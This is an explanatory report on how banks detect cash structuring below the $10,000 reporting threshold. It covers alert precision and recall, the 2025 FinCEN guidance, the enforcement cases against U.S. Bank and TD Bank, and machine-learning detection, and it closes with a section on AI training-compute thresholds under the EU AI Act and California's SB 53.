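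Another of Roberts-Howard's examples is a produce company that withdraws $9,000 in cash every day and explains that it pays its harvest workers daily. The money comes from an account the company holds elsewhere. Over three months it withdrew $627,000, and two currency reports covered only $56,000 of that. Roberts-Howard recommends further investigation because the withdrawals are regularly just below the threshold and the original source of the money is unknown. The two reports do not rule out structuring, since some customers occasionally make a reportable transaction to avoid scrutiny.

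Customers sometimes split cash transactions because of practical restrictions. A shop's insurance policy may limit how much cash can be kept on the premises, so the owner goes to the bank more often. Some banks charge for large cash transactions, and some branches limit daily withdrawals because they have little vault space, so a customer who needs $12,000 might have to visit two branches. Roberts-Howard advises reviewers to consider these reasons but to reject explanations that do not make sense.

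After the review, a designated employee or a committee decides whether to file a suspicious activity report. FinCEN (2025) and four other federal regulators said in joint guidance that transactions at or near $10,000 are not enough by themselves to require one. The guidance does not stop banks from using automated rules for near-threshold amounts, so a bank can raise an alert on the amounts alone and then close it without filing.

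The FFIEC chapter calls the decision to file "an inherently subjective judgment." It tells examiners to focus on whether the bank has a sound process, and not to criticize an individual decision against filing unless the failure is significant or there is evidence of bad faith. The chapter advises banks to record the specific reason for each decision, including decisions not to file. The 2025 guidance relaxed this, saying banks need not document a decision not to file. Banks that stop keeping these records will save time, but may find it harder to tell later which rules produce alerts that don't lead to a filing.

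If the bank files a report, its staff are not allowed to tell the customer, so the customer may continue making the same deposits and the bank may report them again. Under FinCEN's suggested schedule, a bank that filed its first report 30 days after detecting the activity would cover the next 90 days in a second report, due 150 days after detection. The 2025 guidance clarified that banks do not have to conduct a separate review of the customer after each filing, though they had come to treat this as compulsory. They can rely on their ordinary monitoring to pick up further deposits, provided that it is reasonably designed to do so.

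## How often does a near-threshold pattern turn out to be structuring?

Most alerts for deposits just below $10,000 probably concern customers who are not trying to avoid a report. The evidence is indirect, because no public study seems to have sampled such alerts and established what each customer was doing. Banks have published some figures on how many alerts lead them to file a report, and a Treasury audit examined cases in which federal agents had already seized the money. Both are hard to interpret without some arithmetic.

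### Why a good rule produces mostly wrong alerts

Suppose a bank has 100,000 business customers, of whom 200 are structuring. Its detection rule flags 80 percent of those 200 and 2 percent of the other 99,800. That is 160 customers who are structuring and 1,996 who are not. The rule's precision, the share of flagged customers who are structuring, is 160 divided by 2,156, or about 7 percent. Its recall, the share of structuring customers it flags, is 80 percent.

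This is not a bad rule. It is 40 times as likely to flag a customer who is structuring as one who isn't. But the bank has 499 honest customers for each one who is structuring, so even after an alert the odds are about 12 to 1 against structuring. In general,

precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of customers who are structuring (the base rate), r is the recall and f is the share of other customers the rule flags by mistake.

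Catching all 200 structuring customers would raise the rule's precision only to 9 percent. Halving the share of honest customers flagged, from 2 percent to 1 percent, would instead raise it to 14 percent. The base rate matters most, because the same rule would have a precision of 45 percent with 2,000 structuring customers and below 1 percent with 20. No bank knows its own base rate, since it would have to know how many structuring customers it has missed.

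Reviewing the alerts can greatly improve these odds. Suppose the bank's reviewers report 90 percent of the alerts on customers who are structuring and 5 percent of the rest. The bank then files 144 correct reports and about 100 incorrect ones, so 59 percent of its reports are correct. It has reported 11 percent of its alerts. Most published figures are of this last type, the share of alerts reported, which is not enough to work out the precision of either the alerts (7 percent here) or the reports.

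### From alerts to reports

The largest set of figures comes from a survey of 19 large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, a group that represents them. *Getting to Effectiveness* reports that these banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that sorted their alerts by type, 18 percent of alerts concerned structuring.

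Results at smaller institutions varied widely. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study of compliance costs at 11 banks and credit unions, describes a community bank that reviewed about 7,000 alerts in 2018, opened 60 investigations and filed nine reports. In FinCEN's *Report on Outreach to Depository Institutions with Assets under $5 Billion*, another small institution said that its software produced 272 cases in 2009 and its tellers 167, but that the tellers' cases led to nearly nine times as many reports as the software's.

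| Source | Alerts or cases | Reports filed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Policy Institute: 19 large banks, 2017 | About 16 million | 640,000 | 4% |
| GAO: one community bank, 2018 | About 7,000 | 9 | 0.1% |
| FinCEN: one institution's software, 2009 | 272 | 4 | 1.5% |
| FinCEN: the same institution's tellers, 2009 | 167 | 35 | 21% |

These figures cover all kinds of suspicious activity, so the rate for structuring alone could be higher or lower. The first figure also only approximates a conversion rate, because one report can draw on several alerts and some reports begin with a teller rather than the software.

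The institutions FinCEN visited agreed that a referral from a branch was more likely to lead to a report than an automated alert was. The difference is probably real, although its size varies. At one institution, about four of the 20 referrals it received each month became reports, mostly for structuring. At another, about 90 percent did. Tellers can hear a customer ask them not to file a currency report, which is direct evidence of purpose, while software has only amounts and dates. However, one institution told FinCEN that tellers' familiarity with customers sometimes made it hard for them to be objective.

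A bank needs only a reason to suspect structuring to file a report, so a report does not establish that the customer was structuring. The bank rarely learns whether it was right. Some banks file even when they doubt the suspicion. One institution said that its state and federal regulators disagreed during an examination over whether it should have filed a particular report. It has since felt compelled to report similar cases to avoid a citation, whatever its own analysis suggests.

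### From reports to investigations

Among the large banks that kept track, law enforcement followed up on a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports in 2017. At that rate, investigators would have followed up on roughly 26,000 of all 640,000 reports, or one report for every 625 alerts.

The survey counted 3,545 structuring reports that led to an inquiry. If about a quarter of the 640,000 reports concerned structuring, as in recent years, about 2 percent of structuring reports led to one. This estimate is rough and probably low, because not every bank sorted its figures by type.

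Follow-up inquiries are an incomplete measure of how often investigators use reports, because investigators can read a report in FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. FinCEN told the institutions it visited that some of the most useful reports contain everything an investigator needs. Inquiries can also come late. One institution had a customer whose cash smelled strongly of pepper, which drug smugglers sometimes use to confuse sniffer dogs. By the time the Drug Enforcement Administration contacted the institution, its staff had filed seven reports and spent nearly 160 hours on the case.

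Surveys of investigators are much more favorable, but they measure how many investigators use or value the reports, not how many reports are useful. GAO surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies and estimated that more than 72 percent had used BSA reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. An agent who consulted one report in those years would count the same as one who consulted hundreds. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group critical of the reporting system, objected similarly to FinCEN's more recent claim of "90 percent" effectiveness. That number was the share of surveyed officials who said they valued the data, and it does not show how they used the reports. The proportion of structuring reports that help an investigation therefore remains unknown, though it is at least the few percent that prompt an inquiry, if those inquiries are useful.

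### Ordinary reasons for staying below $10,000

A near-threshold pattern is structuring only if the customer was trying to avoid a report, whether or not the money came from crime. A retired couple who split a cash deposit of legally earned savings because they dislike government forms are structuring. A drug dealer who deposits $9,000 without knowing about the currency report is not, though the dealer may be committing a more serious crime.

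Many customers have an ordinary reason for the amounts they deposit or withdraw. Some shops have steady takings or an insurance limit on cash. Jewelers, pawnshops and scrap dealers withdraw cash to buy stock, and building contractors withdraw it to pay day laborers. A reviewer can test most of these explanations because each, if true, should show up in the account in some way other than the size of the deposits.

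| Explanation | What a reviewer can compare | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady takings | Card sales, opening days, similar shops | Cash deposits stay flat while card sales rise and fall |
| Insurance limit | The policy and the dates of deposits | Cash stays on the premises between deposits |
| Bank fees on cash | The bank's own fee schedule | The fee depends on the monthly total, which splitting does not change |
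| Wages or stock bought with cash | Payroll records and invoices | Withdrawals stay at $9,500 however much the business buys or pays |
| Fear of carrying cash | Branches and times of deposits | Several trips on one day with parts of the same sum |

The insurance limit on cash kept on the premises shows how such a test works. Suppose a restaurant takes in $14,000 over a weekend, deposits $9,000 on Monday and brings the other $5,000 on Tuesday. The limit cannot explain this, since the restaurant held $5,000 overnight that it could have deposited on Monday. If the owner had instead used the bank's night safe on Saturday and again on Sunday, the limit would be a plausible reason. The bank would still add these deposits together and file a currency report, because cash deposited over the weekend is treated as received on Monday.

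Some signs of structuring are weaker evidence than they seem. For its 2017 report *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds*, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), which audits the IRS, examined documents from 235 investigations in which agents had used lists of transactions to show structuring. Of these documents, 89 percent listed transactions between $9,000 and $10,000, and 86 percent listed transactions on consecutive days. But a busy grocery store would also show both patterns. Without the same percentages for honest businesses, a reviewer cannot tell from these figures how much weight to give either sign.

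Multiple transactions on the same day, which appeared in 64 percent of the documents, are probably better evidence, because few businesses need two trips to deposit one day's cash. In 40 percent, agents had also interviewed bank employees, who might remember a customer taking back some cash after hearing about the form. Such an account is stronger evidence than any pattern of amounts. However, 29 percent of the documents included transactions above $10,000, which suggests that those customers were not always concerned about a report.

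### What customers said about their purpose

TIGTA also read the records of 229 interviews with the owners of the money. To prove structuring, the government must show that a person arranged the transactions, knew that banks report cash above $10,000, and intended to evade the report. In 141 interviews, or 62 percent, the owner knew that some form was required and admitted to keeping transactions below $10,000 on purpose.

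The 62 percent is the closest published figure to a precision rate for structuring, but it does not apply to banks' alerts. Agents had selected these cases from many others, and in nearly all of them a judge had found enough evidence to approve a seizure, so precision among ordinary alerts must be far lower. The figure could also be too high or too low, because some owners who admitted staying below $10,000 may have done so for another reason, and some of the other owners may have lied.

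In 54 interviews, owners gave explanations that TIGTA's auditors considered reasonable, such as ordinary business deposits, purchases of stock or an insurance limit. The auditors found evidence that agents had considered or checked the explanation in only 11 of these cases. Most interviews took place after the seizure, so the judge who approved it had not heard the owner's account.

Another 30 owners gave reasons that the auditors also called reasonable but that could still describe illegal structuring. Some said that a friend or a bank employee had told them to stay below $10,000, or that they wanted to avoid the trouble of the forms. Keeping deposits below the threshold to avoid the forms is structuring even if the motive is convenience. The customer does not have to know that it is illegal. The Supreme Court required such knowledge in *Ratzlaf* in 1994, but Congress then removed the word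 "willfully" from the statute, so a customer who follows a bank employee's advice can commit a crime without realizing it.

### Where the money came from

TIGTA took a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets through civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring. Civil forfeiture allows the government to take property without convicting its owner. In 252 of the 278 cases they could classify (91 percent), the auditors found no evidence that the money came from crime or was involved in any illegal activity besides the alleged structuring, though the IRS identified tax violations in 21 of the 252. The government kept $17.1 million in the other 231 of those 252 cases. These figures may understate other crimes, because many cases ended in quick settlements and the IRS generally did not refer them for a tax audit. The sample also excluded seizures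 made mainly for money laundering or drug offenses. The IRS replied that the law does not require the money to come from an illegal source, but in October 2014 it had already stopped pursuing forfeitures based solely on legally earned money, except in exceptional circumstances.

During FinCEN's outreach, several banks described the same kind of customer, often an older business owner they had known for decades, who split cash only to protect their privacy or because they feared that a currency report would lead to a tax audit. The banks found it hard to report these customers. FinCEN answered that structuring is itself a crime and that a bank may know little about the rest of a customer's affairs.

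### The October 2025 guidance

According to the first answer in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), joint guidance dated October 9, transactions at or near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report, even if the same person makes a series of them. A bank must still file one if it has reason to suspect evasion, and its monitoring should be able to detect structuring.

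The customer described earlier makes four cash deposits of $9,200 in ten days. The bank has good reason to suspect structuring if she normally deposits $500 a month and tells the reviewer she had the whole $36,800 at the start, but not if she has just begun selling cars and each deposit matches a sale. The guidance matters most when the reviewer finds nothing decisive either way. A cautious bank might once have filed on the amounts alone, but under the guidance it doesn't have to.

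The regulators said their answers changed no legal requirement, and the FFIEC manual had already warned banks not to presume structuring from two deposits of $9,900. Davis Polk's *FinCEN and banking agencies release updated SAR guidance* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, says the first answer restates the existing standard. But another firm's summary, Norton Rose Fulbright's *FinCEN and federal banking agencies issue clarifying FAQs on suspicious activity*, points out that the guidance as a whole relaxes some stricter interpretations in earlier guidance.

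The guidance changed paperwork more tangibly. FinCEN had never required banks to record why they did not file a report, but it had encouraged them to, and many banks treated these records as something regulators expected. The guidance confirmed that they are optional and can usually be short. In the earlier example, the bank closes about 1,900 of its 2,156 alerts without a report. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes recording the reasons for each, dropping these records would save nearly 480 hours. Davis Polk cautions that banks may still want some record to check the quality of their own work or to explain a decision to a regulator. The firm also noted that the examination manual still contained instructions for banks to document their decisions and would need updating.

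How much banks change therefore depends on their examiners. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, Court (2026) told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that the guidance would bring substantial benefits if examiners followed it, and urged FinCEN to make it a binding rule. John Court is general counsel of the Bank Policy Institute, whose members would save money. He said that examiners still demanded exhaustive documentation and had criticized one bank's paperwork on work that law enforcement had commended.

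### Whether banks should report fewer patterns

Supporters of the guidance argue that reports on honest businesses waste effort and obscure more useful reports. John Hurley, the Treasury under secretary responsible for financial crime, called it "a foolish waste of time" for banks to submit structuring data on businesses they know are legitimate. *SAR quality over quantity*, by a lawyer at Adams & Reese, similarly argues that many reports were based largely on cash activity near a threshold, without enough context to connect it to a suspected crime.

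Wrong reports can also harm customers. Hurley said that excessive reporting can lead banks to drop customers, according to AML Intelligence (2025), a trade publication. Many of the institutions FinCEN visited told FinCEN they had policies to end a relationship after a certain number of reports. At one, a third report on a customer prompted a meeting about closing the account. A money services business owned by another generally stopped serving a customer after two reports. A shop with steady takings of $9,000 could be reported that many times without doing anything wrong.

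The case for continuing to report doubtful patterns is largely the one FinCEN made to banks during its outreach. A series of deposits that looks harmless at one bank may look different beside reports from two others, and FinCEN can compare them only if the banks file. Larger sums may also emerge over time. Law enforcement agencies told GAO they feared that proposals to raise the reporting thresholds would deprive them of financial intelligence. The 2025 guidance, which they were not discussing, could have the same effect on a smaller scale.

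The savings from filing fewer structuring reports may be modest. One community bank in GAO's study, which filed mostly on structuring, spent less than two hours investigating and reporting each case. Across the 11 institutions in the study, monitoring and investigation made up about 83 percent of the cost of suspicious activity reporting, while completing and filing the reports made up only about 7 percent. Banks still have to review near-threshold alerts under the guidance, so keeping shorter records of closed alerts could save them more than filing fewer reports.

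On balance, the first answer is sensible. If only 7 percent of alerts are right, a bank that files on the pattern alone sends FinCEN about 13 wrong reports for every right one. Asking for further evidence of purpose should remove many more wrong reports than right ones, if reviewers look for it.

It is harder to say whether the guidance has worked this way. FinCEN counted 1.25 million structuring reports for fiscal 2025, but that year ended nine days before the guidance was issued. A later fall in the number would not be enough to judge by, because banks could have stopped reporting honest shops or could be closing alerts on customers who really were structuring. To find out, a bank could have a second reviewer examine a random sample of closed alerts.

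## What do the banks' rules miss?

A second review of closed alerts could find structuring that the first reviewer overlooked, but it would not find customers whom the rules never flagged. There seems to be no public estimate of the share of structuring customers that American banks' rules catch, known as the rules' recall. It can't be calculated from suspicious activity reports, because banks could have filed the same 1.25 million structuring reports in fiscal 2025 whether they were catching most structuring or very little of it.

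To calculate exactly what share of structuring its rules catch (their recall), a bank would have to know every customer's purpose, including those of customers it had no reason to question. Even a complete list of the country's cash deposits would not show this. The bank can make partial estimates from samples, test cases and later convictions.

### Sampling just under a rule's limits

The most direct method is to investigate some customers who came close to triggering a rule but did not. Consider again the bank with 100,000 business customers, 200 of whom are structuring. Its rule flags 160 of the 200. Suppose that most of the other 40 fell just short of the rule's limits:

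| Customers | Number | Structuring |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the rule | 2,156 | 160 |
| Just under the rule's limits | 3,000 | 30 |
| All others | 94,844 | 10 |

The bank cannot see the last column, but it can pick 300 of the 3,000 near-limit customers at random and investigate them as if the rule had flagged them. If three turn out to be structuring, the bank would estimate that 1 percent of the group, or 30 customers, are doing so. Its estimated recall would then be 160 / (160 + 30), or 84 percent.

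This estimate is uncertain because it depends on only three cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for three in 300 runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 percent, so recall could be from 65 to 96 percent. The estimate is also probably too high, because it leaves out the ten structuring customers who were nowhere near the limits. Sampling is very unlikely to find any of them, since a random sample of 300 from the last group would contain none about 97 percent of the time.

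Mistakes by reviewers can push the estimate in the other direction. In the earlier example, reviewers reported 90 percent of structuring customers and 5 percent of honest ones. At those rates, they would report about 18 of the 300 sampled customers, 15 of them wrongly. If the bank treated every report as correct, it would compare 244 reports from alerts with about 176 that it had apparently missed, and conclude that its recall was only 58 percent.

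### What U.S. Bank found below its limits

For at least five years, U.S. Bank, which FinCEN penalized for capping its alerts, tested items that fell just short of its alert limits. The Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which the bank's parent company agreed to, describes the tests. Each month, staff examined a small sample of items that had missed a limit by less than 10 percent. By October 2009 they had tested 47 items, and 17 had led to a suspicious activity report. An internal memo gave the rate as 26 percent, but 17 out of 47 is 36 percent.

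Later results were higher. In November 2011 an employee said that over the past year between 30 and 80 percent of the sampled items had led to a report, depending on which of four rules he was testing. The average was 50 percent, according to FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018). The 19 large banks in the Bank Policy Institute's survey filed one report for every 25 alerts they reviewed. The items U.S. Bank was ignoring were far more likely to merit a report than the alerts other banks were investigating, so its limits were clearly too high.

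Calculating the bank's recall from these percentages would also require the number of items just under the limits, which neither document gives, and some idea of what lay further below. The items covered all kinds of suspicious activity, so the rate for structuring may have been different.

The bank stopped the tests in April 2012. The reason recorded in the official minutes was that most of the customers concerned would eventually cross the limits anyway. The employee who proposed this reason admitted that it rested on a small sample in which fewer than half of the customers had crossed them. According to the Department of Justice, the bank stopped mainly because the tests kept finding suspicious activity and it didn't have enough investigators to deal with it.

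### Planted cases and later convictions

A bank can also add invented customers who structure their deposits to a copy of its records and count how many its rules flag. Because the bank planted these cases, it knows the right answer for each one. If the rules flag 40 of 50, their recall on those cases is 80 percent. Jensen and colleagues similarly added splitting to simulated transactions to test their measure of bunching.

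Tests that use invented customers are limited by the testers' choices about how those customers behave. If the testers copy the examples in the examination manual, rules based on the same manual will do very well. These tests are most useful for finding faults, such as a rule that has stopped receiving data from some branches. They can't show what proportion of real customers behave like the invented ones.

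A third method takes people convicted of structuring and checks whether the bank had flagged them. Suppose 20 customers are convicted after tips from informants, and the bank's rules had flagged 14 of them. This suggests a recall of 70 percent, with a confidence interval from 46 to 88 percent. The comparison is fair only if investigators found these customers independently of the bank. If most of the cases had started with the bank's reports, the bank would appear to catch nearly everyone.

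Convicted customers are also an unusual group. Their schemes were probably larger or longer-running than most, which gave the rules more chances to flag them. A bank could reduce this problem by using its tellers' referrals as a second, independent list and checking how many of those customers the software also flagged. But customers who make a teller suspicious may be unusual too.

### Deposits spread over banks, people or weeks

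A detection rule flags customers whose deposits look different from those of honest customers. When a bank sees only part of a structured series, the deposits are harder to distinguish from honest ones. In the earlier example, an alert multiplied the odds that a customer was structuring by 40, from 1 to 499 to about 1 to 12. If the bank saw only part of the series and the evidence multiplied the odds by five, they would rise only to about 1 to 100.

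Detection rules can look beyond the same-day totals that currency reports require, but each way of spreading deposits removes a different link between them.

| Deposits spread over | What the bank can still count | Missing link |
|---|---|---|
| Several banks | Deposits at its own branches | A record that the accounts at each bank belong to one customer |
| Several people | Each person's deposits | Evidence that they are acting together |
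| Several weeks | Deposits within the rule's period | Evidence that the cash came from one sum |

For deposits at several banks, the missing information exists, but no single organization has all of it.

When several people make the deposits, the bank may find some of the links between them in its own records, such as a shared address or account, but people can share these for ordinary reasons.

Adding up deposits over more weeks catches more of the structuring that is spread out over time, but it also counts more of the ordinary takings of honest shops. To tell the two apart, the bank would need to know whether the customer already had all the cash when the deposits began, and it has no record of cash it has not yet received.

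### Large cash flows at TD Bank

Banks sometimes miss activity that is much easier to see than split deposits. In October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over its anti-money-laundering failures. FinCEN imposed a $1.3 billion penalty and found that the bank had failed to report about $1.5 billion of suspicious transactions. The OCC, which regulates national banks, added a $450 million penalty (OCC 2024).

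The bank admitted the details in a second *Statement of Facts* from the Department of Justice. Da Ying Sze and his associates moved about $474 million through the bank between January 2018 and February 2021. Sze brought in cash openly, sometimes more than $1 million in a day, and deposited it in other people's accounts. He was not structuring, and the bank filed currency reports on the deposits. But 564 of those reports, covering about $413 million, did not name him as the person who brought in the cash.

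TD Bank had plenty of other evidence. An internal report in February 2020 identified two of the network's companies as buying $8.5 million of official bank checks, nearly all with cash. The report went only to the executive in charge of BSA compliance, who did not read it carefully because she thought others had received it too. Branch staff sent referrals describing possible money laundering, but the compliance department had too few people to handle them and told several branches to stop sending new ones on the same customers. The bank eventually reported the network but left out Sze and about 30 percent of the suspicious activity.

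A second network posed as jewelry wholesalers and deposited more than $122 million in cash in one account. The bank's software never raised an alert on that account. In about 2011, the bank had switched off its rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to adjust and restore them, but it left them off until late 2022. The Department of Justice calculated that one of these rules would have raised about 161 alerts on the jewelry account in 13 months, and another 271 on accounts Sze's network controlled.

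Checking the rule against these known criminals shows that it would have given the bank many chances to catch both networks, but not that the bank would have acted on them. Staff had already made two referrals about the jewelry network, yet the bank filed no suspicious activity report until law enforcement contacted it.

TD Bank had also disabled two rules more relevant to structuring, which were meant to detect funnel accounts. A funnel account receives cash deposits in one area, often below the reporting threshold, and the money is soon withdrawn somewhere else. According to FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the bank switched the rules off in 2013 because of problems with its data, although staff knew that they had produced useful reports. It ignored later requests to restore one of them. Withdrawals from TD Bank accounts at cash machines in Colombia rose from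 $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021, though not all of this money necessarily came from small cash deposits.

### Rule, coverage or follow-up

Both banks had failures at every stage, but in different proportions.

| Stage | U.S. Bank | TD Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Caps on the six rules that produced the most alerts | Rules for business cash and funnel accounts switched off for years |
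| Coverage | No automated monitoring of money transfers by people without accounts | No automated monitoring of 92 percent of transactions |
| Follow-up | Fewer than 100 reviews of more than 57,000 customers flagged for wire transfers in one month | Backlogs, unread reports and discouraged referrals |

The 92 percent figure covers January 2018 to April 2024 and counts transactions by number. By value, the share was 74 percent, or $18.3 trillion. Most of the unmonitored transactions were electronic payments and checks, so the figure does not mean that the bank ignored 92 percent of its cash. But the gap in monitoring did make cash schemes harder to notice after the deposit. The jewelry network quickly transferred about $120 million to its other accounts at the bank, and the rule for fast-moving money did not cover internal transfers.

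Another gap at U.S. Bank would have affected repeated deposits in particular. Once an account had triggered an alert, the bank's rules could not flag it again for 90 days. A 2013 review of just three rules found that this had suppressed about 6,888 alerts that the bank considered productive. The bank later reexamined activity it had missed because of suppressed alerts, mostly covering six-month periods, and filed 1,528 late reports on $318 million of transactions.

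The share of structuring customers that a bank reports depends on its data and staff as well as its rules. Suppose a bank's data include the deposits of 90 percent of its structuring customers, its rules flag 80 percent of those customers, staff review 70 percent of the alerts, and reviewers report 90 percent of the real cases they see. The bank then reports 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9, or about 45 percent, of its structuring customers. Flagging 90 percent instead of 80 would raise this to 51 percent, while reviewing every alert would raise it to 65 percent.

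TD Bank knew about the case against U.S. Bank. In 2018 a senior executive told an internal committee that TD Bank, unlike U.S. Bank, tested below the limits of every rule. But it had effectively stopped such testing by the start of that year, and from 2018 through 2022 it tested only one of its roughly 40 rules. FinCEN found that the bank's earlier adjustments had focused on reducing false alerts. Judged only by false alerts, almost any higher limit looks like an improvement, because the bank doesn't see the cases it has begun to miss.

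These two banks came to public attention because their programs were unusually poor, so they don't show how the average bank performs. Sze tried many institutions and said TD Bank was by far the most permissive. If launderers look for weak banks, a few such banks may account for much of the laundering that goes undetected.

### Sharing information between banks

Sharing records could link deposits made at different banks. In 2021 Congress made it a purpose of the BSA to establish frameworks for sharing information among banks, regulators and law enforcement. FinCEN's order against TD Bank gives an example of how this might help. Another bank had opened accounts for the jewelry network and closed them within a month, at about the time the network started using TD Bank. TD Bank learned of this only later. An earlier warning would have given it a strong reason to look closely at the new accounts,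 though it already had good reasons to do so and failed to act on them.

A laundering scheme that passes through several institutions can look normal within each one and become recognizable only when its parts are viewed together. But banks may be unwilling or legally unable to give one another their customers' full records. *Towards Collaborative Anti-Money Laundering Among Financial Institutions* (2025) proposes a way for them to detect laundering jointly while keeping their transaction networks private. In these networks, each account is a point and each transfer is a line between two points.

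This approach suits transfers better than cash. A transfer has a sender and a receiver, so it can link accounts at two banks. Cash deposits at different banks have no such link, so the banks would need another way to establish that they share a customer, such as matching encrypted tax numbers.

Joint detection would also create more false alerts, because many honest businesses use more than one bank. Suppose sharing raised the recall of the rule in the earlier example from 80 to 90 percent and the share of honest customers flagged from 2 to 3 percent. The banks would catch 20 more structuring customers but also flag 998 more honest ones, and precision would fall from about 7 percent to under 6. Sharing would be more useful if banks used it to investigate customers who already looked suspicious, since it would then add evidence without adding as many alerts.

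### Machine-learning models

A machine-learning model learns from past examples which combinations of features indicate laundering, rather than relying on limits chosen by staff. In principle, it could detect a series of deposits that narrowly misses several rules. There is still little evidence that models do this for structuring, partly because researchers rarely have access to real bank data.

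In a 2020 study, Jullum and colleagues ran one of the few tests on real data, at the Norwegian bank DNB. According to *Tracking financial crime through code and law* (2025), a review of compliance technology, their model reduced manual reviews by 51 percent and detected 80 percent of suspicious cases. The result is promising for efficiency, but the 80 percent is a share of cases that someone had already identified as suspicious. If a bank knew about 160 of its 200 structuring customers, a model that detected 80 percent of those would find 128, or 64 percent of the total. The model might also find some of the unknown 40, but the test would count those as false alerts.

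If a bank trains a model on its past reports, every structuring customer the old rules missed counts as honest in the training data. The model may then learn to miss the same people.

Synthetic data avoid this problem because researchers know which transactions they generated as laundering. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) tested LightGBM, a model that combines many small decision trees, on a synthetic dataset in which 0.1 percent of transactions were laundering. At the chosen setting, the model raised 0.51 alerts per 10,000 transactions. About 89 percent of the alerts were correct, and they included 64 laundering transactions.

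That precision is very high, but the same figures imply very low recall. If 64 correct alerts were 89 percent of the total, there were about 72 alerts. At 0.51 alerts per 10,000 transactions, the model must have examined about 1.4 million transactions, of which roughly 1,400 were laundering. It caught between 4 and 5 percent of them. The model's overall score in the study was 0.0469, on a measure that averages precision over all levels of recall. A perfect model would score 1 and random guessing about 0.001. The model was much better than guessing, but its score implies that if the bank tried to catch most of the laundering, nearly all its alerts would be wrong.

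Neither figure would necessarily hold for real customers, because the program that generated the data determined how launderers behaved and how much they resembled everyone else. A model can do well by learning patterns specific to the program, or badly because the program made the two groups unrealistically similar. The study describes synthetic data as a first step before a planned test of the model on real data with Rwanda's central bank and financial intelligence agency.

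Other models are designed to use more of each customer's history. *Representation learning with a transformer by contrastive learning for money laundering detection* (2025) applies a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to the raw sequence of transactions instead of monthly totals. The order and timing of transactions could help the model detect deposits spread over weeks, but they still would not show whether the cash had come from a single sum.

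### Network models of smurfing

Network models are designed to find the connections between people that the banks' rules miss. *GARG-AML against Smurfing* (2025) scores each account by how closely the transfers around it resemble smurfing, using density, the share of possible links between accounts that actually exist. Suppose one account pays five others, and all five pay the same final account. All ten possible links between the five intermediaries and the two end accounts exist, so the density there is 1. If the five never pay each other, none of the ten possible links among them exists, so the density there is 0. Ordinary groups, such as families or trading partners, would usually have a less extreme pattern. But a company that pays five employees who all rent from the same landlord would match the smurfing pattern exactly, so a reviewer would still have to check what the payments were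 for.

The study tested its score on several synthetic datasets. When there were few known cases to learn from, the score was competitive with graph neural networks, which are more complex models that learn from the whole network. Its densities are also easier to explain to a reviewer. The study calls the method "not a complete solution" for detecting smurfing. Because the data were synthetic, the results show that the score can recognize the simulated patterns, but not how common those patterns are among real smurfs or how many honest groups share them.

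Search speed is another obstacle, because a large bank has a vast number of possible paths between accounts. *BlazingAML* (2026) presents a faster way to search for patterns with several stages. This would let a bank check more accounts, but the search can find only the patterns that someone has specified.

All of these network methods need a record of who paid whom, which cash does not provide. If five people each deposit cash and then send the money to one account, a network model can connect them through the transfers. If they leave the money in their own accounts, there are no transfers to connect them, and the bank has to rely on its records of who came to the counter.

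A bank could run a model and its existing rules on the same real accounts to find out whether the model improves on the rules. Reviewers would then examine random samples of customers flagged by both, by the rules alone, by the model alone and by neither, without knowing which group each customer came from. The first three groups would show what each system adds, and the last would show what both miss. The last group would need by far the largest sample, because it might contain only one structuring customer among several thousand.

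## Do AI training runs cluster below compute thresholds?

Laws on artificial intelligence now contain computation thresholds that resemble the $10,000 threshold for cash. A developer could stay below one by training a smaller model. It could also split a training run into parts and conceal that they belong together, which is a form of compute structuring. Nobody seems to have published a test for bunching below these thresholds. The public data are too sparse and imprecise for a convincing test, and a cluster of smaller models would not show that anyone had split a run.

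### The size of a training run

A training run is the long computation in which a model learns from data. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Software repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the model predicts the next token better. Developers measure the size of the run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic.

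Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide from a research group that keeps a database of AI models, gives a common rule for language models:

computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Running a token through the model takes about two operations for each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the training took about 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those parameters count.

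Someone who knows the hardware but not the model can estimate a training run's compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the running time. The estimate is uncertain because chips in large runs typically reach only 30 to 50 percent of their maximum speed. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a maximum of about 990 trillion operations a second, for 30 days. The run uses 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 30 percent of maximum speed and 1.3 × 10²⁵ at 50 percent. The European Union's main threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, lies between the two.

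### What each threshold triggers

| Threshold | Law | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | EU AI Act, as the European Commission interprets it | Adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU AI Act | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity |
| 10²⁶ operations | California's SB 53 | Publish a report when releasing the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents |

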